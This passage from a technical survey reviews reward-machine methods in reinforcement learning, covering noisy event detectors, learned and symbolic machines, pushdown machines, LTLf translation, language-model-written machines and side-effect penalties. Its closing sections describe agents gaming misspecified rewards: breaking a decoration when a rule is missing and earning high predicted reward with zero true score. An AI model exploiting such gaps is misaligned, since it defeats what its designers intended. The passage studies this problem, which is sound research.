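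The paper plots its learning curves in a way that favours the comparison methods. It shows the median of 30 runs for the learned machines, but the best of 30 runs at each point for A3C, ACER and PPO, and the best of five for DDQN. The learned machines' advantage is therefore convincing for these tasks. But all three tasks pose much the same problem, in which a long, uniform hallway separates a clue from the place where the agent needs it, and the designers had already chosen suitable events for each task.

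Toro Icarte and colleagues list that choice of events among the method's limitations. They also had no way to carry over what the agent had learned when it switched to a new machine, and it was unclear how to handle a labelling function that makes mistakes.

### When the detector is only guessing

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), by Li, Chen, Klassen, Toro Icarte, McIlraith and others, addresses the problem of mistaken labels. A person again writes the reward machine, but the agent has an imperfect detector instead of a correct labelling function. The agent receives the true rewards during training but not afterwards.

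In the paper's example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite, but it has an estimate of how likely each square is to contain gold. One square that actually contains pyrite has an estimate of 0.6.

Li and colleagues prove that the problem amounts to acting under partial observability, where the hidden state consists of the environment state and the machine state. The detector does not affect which behaviour is best, because it only processes observations the agent already has, but it can make that behaviour easier to learn if the agent uses it to infer the machine state. They compare three ways of doing this.

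The simplest method, called Naive, treats the detector's best guess as true. The detector gives the pyrite square a 0.6 probability of being gold, so one dig there moves the machine to "has gold", and nothing later corrects the mistake. The robot learned to dig there and go straight to the depot.

Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps a probability for each machine state. After each step, it computes

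*b*ₜ(*u*) = Σ *b*ₜ₋₁(*u′*) · P(σ),

where the sum covers every earlier machine state *u′* and label σ for which δᵤ(*u′*, σ) = *u*, and P(σ) is the detector's probability for that label. This looks more careful, but it treats every reading as fresh evidence. If the robot digs at a square with an estimate of 0.3, the probability that it has gold rises to 0.3. A second dig at the same square raises it to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and ten digs raise it to 0.97. In reality the square either contains gold or it doesn't, so the figure should stay at 0.3. The robot learned to dig repeatedly in the same place.

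Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) predicts the probabilities of the machine states directly from the whole history. In most of the experiments, it used a recurrent network trained on episodes labelled with the true machine states. Li and colleagues show that only TDM can always give the right probabilities under partial observability, while the other methods can be wrong even with an ideal detector. IBU, for example, cannot lower the probability of a machine state that has no exits, even if a later observation rules that state out.

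The three methods were also tested in two gridworlds with image observations and in a simulated robot world. In Traffic Light, the agent has to fetch a package and drive home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. In Kitchen, it has to make sure three chores are done, each of which has a one-in-three chance of being done already. In Colour Matching, the robot has to touch a pillar of the colour named in its instruction.

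| World | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs at the pyrite square, then leaves | digs repeatedly in the same places | digs at several different squares |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | stays outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | effective | effective | effective |

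The failure in Traffic Light happens because the agent's camera faces forwards, so the agent cannot see the light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so the best guess is always that the agent has done nothing wrong. In Kitchen, IBU treats each step outside as another one-in-three chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, its estimate reaches 98%, and the agent has no reason to go in. Naive succeeds there partly by luck, since its best guess is that every chore still needs doing.

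Across eight runs per method, TDM learned about as fast and performed about as well as an agent with the correct labelling function. A recurrent agent that didn't use the reward machine made almost no progress in any of the worlds. This is good evidence that a reward machine can still help when event detection is imperfect. However, TDM needed correct labels for its training data, which included 2,000 episodes in each of the three larger worlds. It also needs a new model for each reward machine, and it may do badly if some transitions are rare in the data.

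A general-purpose model might reduce this work. Li and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4o pictures of the Traffic Light grid and asked for the colour of the agent's square. With those answers, Naive and IBU inferred the machine state on recorded episodes almost as accurately as with a detector trained for the task. But naming the colour of a square is an easy test, and using GPT-4o does not fix the flaws in Naive and IBU.

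### Learning a machine from noisy labels

An agent may have neither a reward machine nor a reliable way to detect events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows that when events are rare, even a small error rate can make many detections wrong. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when there is coffee and when there isn't, and only 2 of the 108 squares in an office have coffee. When the sensor reports coffee, it is right only about 65% of the time.

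Their method, Prob-IRM, turns each recorded episode into ten possible versions by drawing events at random according to their probabilities. A logic-learning program then looks for a small reward machine that correctly classifies most of these versions as successes, failures or unfinished attempts. The program may ignore unlikely versions if fitting them would make the machine more complicated. The agent looks for a new machine when the current one predicts episode outcomes badly.

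Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on office tasks and in the water world. They set the sensor for each task's first event to be right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time when it reported something. In most cases Prob-IRM matched an agent with a correct hand-written machine, although it often took longer to learn. An earlier method that ignores noise did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with imperfect ones.

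Long tasks remain a problem. With every sensor at 80%, agents could learn to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and mostly failed with five. Error-free records of successful episodes become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. Prob-IRM also updates its probabilities as IBU does, so an agent that stays on one square for two more steps can go from 65% to 96% sure that it has coffee. Parac and colleagues found that this had little effect in their experiments, but the results in Kitchen show that it can ruin a policy. Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent always learns for certain whether an episode succeeded.

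Noise can affect the rewards as well as the labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; first published at AAAI in 2022) describes how to learn machines whose rewards vary at random.

### Doing without a labelling function

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Thomas Krug and Daniel Neider object to the labelling function itself. Somebody has to write one for each environment, and most standard environments do not come with one. It has to be general enough for many tasks yet detailed enough for each. Even a simple reward for reaching one particular square requires an event for that square.

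Some researchers try to learn from data what the event words mean, but Krug and Neider remove the events. In a symbolic reward machine, each transition has a condition on the raw state of the environment, such as "*x* and *y* are both at least 5 and less than 6". Their algorithm, LSRM, also learns the machine. It starts with a one-state machine and compares the rewards the machine predicts with those the agent receives. After a mismatch, it stores the episode and uses a logic solver to find a machine that fits all the stored episodes with as few states as possible. In one version, a person supplies the possible conditions; in the other, the person gives only their general form, such as a range for each coordinate, and the solver fills in the numbers.

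On two office tasks with whole-number positions, both versions learned optimal policies. The policies were good but not optimal when positions were continuous, and in a task where a car has to climb two hills in turn. The conditions that the solver found in the continuous office were almost exact, with a largest error of about 0.002 for a room whose true boundaries were 5 and 6.

These results answer the objection for environments whose state consists of a few meaningful numbers. A range of *x* and *y* coordinates can describe a room, but ranges of pixel brightness cannot usefully describe coffee or a red light. A robot with a camera still needs something to turn images into terms that a condition can use. LSRM also treats every mismatch in reward as proof that the machine is wrong, so it depends on exact rewards.

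In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) use even less information. They infer a reward machine, including its labelling function, from the states an agent passes through and information about its policy, without observing rewards or events. They demonstrate the method in several gridworlds.

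## What a reward machine can specify, and what it leaves to the designer

Whether a person writes a reward machine or an agent learns one, the machine has finitely many states, and this limits the tasks it can describe. In the JAIR article, Toro Icarte and colleagues state the limit exactly:

- One machine state is enough for any Markovian reward function, because the machine can output that function at every step.
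- The reward may also depend on the past, provided that a finite set of regular expressions can separate the histories it treats differently. A regular expression is a pattern made from single steps by joining patterns in sequence, choosing between them, or repeating them any number of times.
- No reward machine can express a reward that depends on a property of the history beyond the reach of regular expressions, such as how many times the agent has visited a state.

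The last restriction applies to counts with no upper limit. A machine can reward the fifth visit to the office with five states, one for each number of earlier visits from zero to four. But if the count has no limit, two different counts must eventually share a state, and the machine then treats them alike.

The table shows four basic kinds of task within this limit.

| Kind of task | Example | How the machine expresses it |
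|---|---|---|
| Sequence | get wood, then use the toolshed | one state per stage |
| Either order | get iron and wood in either order, then use the factory | four states: neither, iron only, wood only, both |
| Endless patrol | visit A, B, C and D over and over | four states in a loop, with a reward for each lap and no terminal state |
| "Never do X" | never step on a decoration | a transition from every state to an ending without reward |

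A designer can combine these, as in the office patrol, which also forbids breaking decorations.

### Adding a stack

Some tasks need more memory. Varricchione and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent has to find a treasure and then leave by retracing its path. Ten moves in four directions allow over a million possible sequences, and an ordinary reward machine would need enough states to tell them apart.

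Their pushdown reward machine has a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. Each transition depends on the machine state, the current events and the top item, and can remove that item or put new ones on top. As the agent travels to the treasure, the machine puts each move on the stack. If the agent went right, right and up, then "up" is on top when it finds the treasure, so the next correct move is down. The machine then removes "up", which exposes "right", so the agent has to go left, and then left again.

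A reward machine with a stack can reward any behaviour that a deterministic context-free language can describe. This class includes all the regular languages, as well as nested patterns such as matching brackets.

The drawback is that the agent may have to learn what to do for every possible stack. With four symbols and at most ten items, there are 1,398,101 possible stacks, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that see only the top *k* items. In the maze, a policy with *k* = 1 has to distinguish only five cases: the four directions and an empty stack. This is enough, because the top item alone determines the next move back.

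For other tasks, they give a test of whether seeing the top *k* items of the stack is enough. If situations that differ only below those items always have the same value and the same best actions, an agent that sees only the top *k* can do as well as one that sees the whole stack. But checking this requires first solving the problem with the whole stack visible.

In the experiments, an agent that saw only the top item of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 squares. An agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest. Varricchione and colleagues also tested counting reward automata, proposed by Bester and colleagues in 2024, which use counters instead of a stack. Two counters can express more than one stack can, but in the maze they have to encode the entire path as a number. The counting agent solved only the smallest maze with Q-learning and none with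 counterfactual replay. The time limit on episodes probably contributed to these failures, because updating the counters took exponentially many operations.

The result was closer on a task from the counting paper, in which the agent had to visit A until B appeared and then visit C as many times as it had visited A. The counting agent with replay and the agent that saw the top of the stack performed about equally well. Varricchione and colleagues recommend choosing between the two kinds of machine case by case.

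### Writing the task as a formula

Even when a reward machine can express a task, drawing the machine's states and transitions may not be the easiest way to specify it. In 2019, Camacho and colleagues proposed that designers write the task in whichever formal language suits it and have software translate the result into a reward machine. Learning methods such as QRM would then work with all of these languages. The designer pairs each reward with a formula, and the agent receives the reward at each step where its history so far satisfies the formula.

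They write the coffee task in LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences:

□¬decoration ∧ ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ □(coffee → □(office ↔ final))

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and "final" is true only at the last step of the history so far. The first part forbids stepping on decorations, and the second requires coffee and then the office. The third part requires that, once the agent has coffee, it is in the office at the last step and no earlier. Without the third part, the history would still satisfy the formula after the delivery, and the agent would collect another reward of 1 at every step.

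The translation first turns the formula into a finite automaton, which reads the events and either accepts or rejects the history after each step. This formula needs four states:

1. In "no coffee", the event "coffee" leads to "has coffee", and a decoration leads to "failed".
2. In "has coffee", the event "office" leads to "delivered", and a decoration leads to "failed".
3. "Delivered" is the only accepting state. Any further step leads to "failed", because the office visit is no longer the last step.
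4. The automaton never leaves "failed", since nothing the agent does later can satisfy the formula.

The second stage gives a reward of 1 to every transition into the accepting state and 0 to all others. No reward can follow "delivered" or "failed", so a designer can treat both as terminal states, which leaves the familiar two-state reward machine for the coffee task. If there are several formulas, their automata run in parallel and the machine adds up their rewards. The numbers of states multiply, so three automata with four states each can produce a machine with 64 states.

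A single formula can also produce a very large automaton, doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case, although Camacho and colleagues note that existing tools work well in practice.

Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, and only some of its formulas can be translated into reward machines. Safe formulas, such as "always avoid zombies", can be translated because any violation shows up after finitely many steps, and co-safe formulas, such as "eventually coffee, and then eventually the office", because finitely many steps are enough to satisfy them. All of LTLf can be translated, as can regular expressions and PLTL, a logic about the past. For TLA+, a language for designing concurrent systems, Camacho and colleagues claim only that a subset can be translated.

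"Visit A infinitely often" cannot be translated into a reward machine, because no finite history determines whether it is true. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) counts this as an advantage of LTL over reward machines. A reward machine can instead give a reward for each visit to A, but that is a different objective, since it also favours frequent visits over rare ones.

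Middleton and colleagues released a tool in 2020 that performs some of these translations.

### Teaching the agent the event words

A formula is of no use to an agent that cannot recognise coffee or a decoration. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, have the agent learn such words from examples. Their method has three stages:

1. A neural network trains on recorded episodes whose labels show which event words are true in each state, and learns to predict those labels.
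2. The designer writes a reward machine using any combination of the words. The network's predictions drive the machine, so the agent can work out its own rewards.
3. The agent learns the task by ordinary reinforcement learning, without any reward from outside.

Rewards may be too rare for this to work, so the agent also learns from the recordings how close it is to making each word true or false. It combines these estimates to shape its rewards. For "red and triangle" it takes the smaller of the two estimates, and for "red or triangle" the larger. Five words need only ten estimates, however many tasks the designer builds from them. These rules are approximate. For example, an agent near a red circle and a blue triangle gets a high estimate for "red and triangle", even if the only red triangle is far away.

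Li and colleagues tested the method in a grid with six coloured shapes, using 5,000 recorded episodes of random movement. They also tested it with a simulated robot arm, two drawers and three boxes, using 350 episodes they recorded by steering the arm themselves. They worked with at most one box in each of these episodes.

In the grid, the agents solved three tasks almost perfectly: visiting triangles in a set order, visiting all six objects under ordering rules, and visiting three colours while avoiding triangles. On a fourth task, repeating a circuit of three triangles, they averaged 5.36 circuits, compared with 3 in the best recording. The robot learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, which no recording showed. It was less reliable at finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer, averaging a score of 0.61 out of 1.

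Three comparison methods were trained on whole tasks instead of separate words, and none of them reliably learned any of the seven tasks. One trained a network to predict the rewards directly, but in the robot world its agent earned high predicted rewards while its true score stayed at zero. The robot also scored zero on every task when Li and colleagues removed the estimates of closeness to each word.

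These results are good evidence that an agent can learn a small vocabulary once and reuse it for new tasks. Somebody still has to choose the words and label the examples, which Li and colleagues did with a hand-written program. They also warn that if the agent misreads a word, a correct specification can reward harmful behaviour.

### Machines written by language models

A designer can also describe the task in English and let a language model write the reward machine. Li and colleagues tried this with two OpenAI models on their four grid tasks. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 on twelve tasks in three simulated worlds and compared its reward machines with ones written by experts.

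| Test | Model | Correct machines |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, event words supplied | GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Li and colleagues, event words supplied | o3 | 20 of 20 |
| Parac, Ardon and colleagues, model chooses the event words | Gemma 4 | 114 of 120 |
| Parac, Ardon and colleagues, event words supplied | Gemma 4 | 120 of 120 |

Gemma's six failures were malformed machines, which software can usually detect. GPT-4o's five failures are more worrying because they were valid machines that rewarded the wrong behaviour. Each had one wrong transition. All five came from the task of visiting six objects under ordering rules, for which the authors' own machine has 10 states and 18 transitions.

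In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), the language model also writes the code that detects events. One model drafts the machine and the code, a second criticises them, and a person can correct the result. Using machines from GPT-4o, agents solved long puzzles with keys and doors that none of the comparison methods solved. On 1,000 further tasks, larger models were correct much more often than smaller ones. But another language model did the grading, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with expert-written machines.

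The high success rates may not extend to larger specifications. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) found that at most 26.6% of the models' attempts had valid syntax, and only 8.6% were semantically correct. TLA+ specifications can describe whole concurrent systems, so they are much harder to write than a reward machine for visiting coloured shapes.

All these figures measure how well a model translates a description that somebody has already written, so a perfect translation would still omit anything the description left out. Li and colleagues' prompt for the six-object task even stated what should happen if the agent visited an object out of order.

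### When a clause is missing

Suppose the designer of the reward machine for the coffee task forgets the rule about decorations, so stepping on one has no effect on the task. The shortest route to the coffee and then the office takes 8 steps and crosses a decoration, while the route around it takes 10. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward for delivering the coffee is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, on the eighth step and 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, on the tenth.

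With the rule in place, the short route earns nothing, so the best policy goes around the decoration. If the designer leaves the rule out, the machine is still formally correct and still gives a reward of 1 for delivered coffee, but the best policy breaks the decoration. The convergence proof for CRM also still applies, so a tabular agent that explores enough will reliably learn to break it.

A readable specification does help with some mistakes, and a neural network that predicts rewards doesn't provide one. Li and colleagues found GPT-4o's wrong transitions by checking the machines by hand. They also argue that auditors could read, simulate and formally verify a reward machine before anyone deploys the agent. Constraints are explicit, so a reader of the coffee formula can see which part protects the decorations and add a similar part for vases.

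Inspection helps much less with a rule that nobody thought of. Every transition in the shortened coffee machine looks right, so a reader will notice the missing rule only if they think of decorations on their own. If the designer also left "decoration" out of the events, the specification lacks the event needed to state the rule. Formal verification has the same weakness, because somebody must first state the property to check.

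Reward machines probably make it easier to say what should happen in what order, especially for someone who already knows the rules. But the experiments described here measured how well agents learn and how well language models translate, not whether people make fewer mistakes with reward machines than with ordinary reward code.

In the JAIR article, Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge the problem of missing clauses, writing that a designer may forget to penalise an unwanted change to the environment, or the agent may find an unintended way to earn reward. They also cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that a hand-written reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants. They say that reward machines "in general do not address this problem".

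They suggest combining reward machines with demonstrations or feedback from people. For example, a designer could specify the states and transitions, and the agent could infer each state's reward function from expert demonstrations. If the experts always walk around decorations, the agent might learn to avoid them without being given that rule. This would work only if the demonstrations included situations where decorations mattered. The inferred reward functions might also be harder to read than the rest of the machine.

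Klassen's work on side effects starts from the same gap. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, published at AAMAS the following year, assume that the objective may be incomplete and add a term for everyone else who uses the environment. When the agent finishes its task in state *s′*, its reward becomes

α₁ · *r* + γ · α₂ · Σ P(*V*) · *V*(*s′*).

Here *r* is the agent's ordinary reward for the last step. Each *V* is a guess at how much future reward others can expect from *s′*, and P(*V*) is the probability of that guess. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other people's. At earlier steps, the agent receives only α₁ · *r*. Another version depends on whether others can still use their skills after the agent has finished.

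In the coffee example, suppose the office's other users can expect a future reward of 1 if the decoration is intact and 0 if it is broken. With α₁ = 1, the longer route becomes better once α₂ exceeds about 0.26. The designer no longer needs a rule about decorations, but the agent needs a reasonable estimate of what other people value. If none of the guesses about their values gives the decoration any weight, the agent will still break it. Alamdari and colleagues point out that a variant penalising only harm to others has a further problem, because the agent may cause some damage and then do just enough good elsewhere to make up for it.
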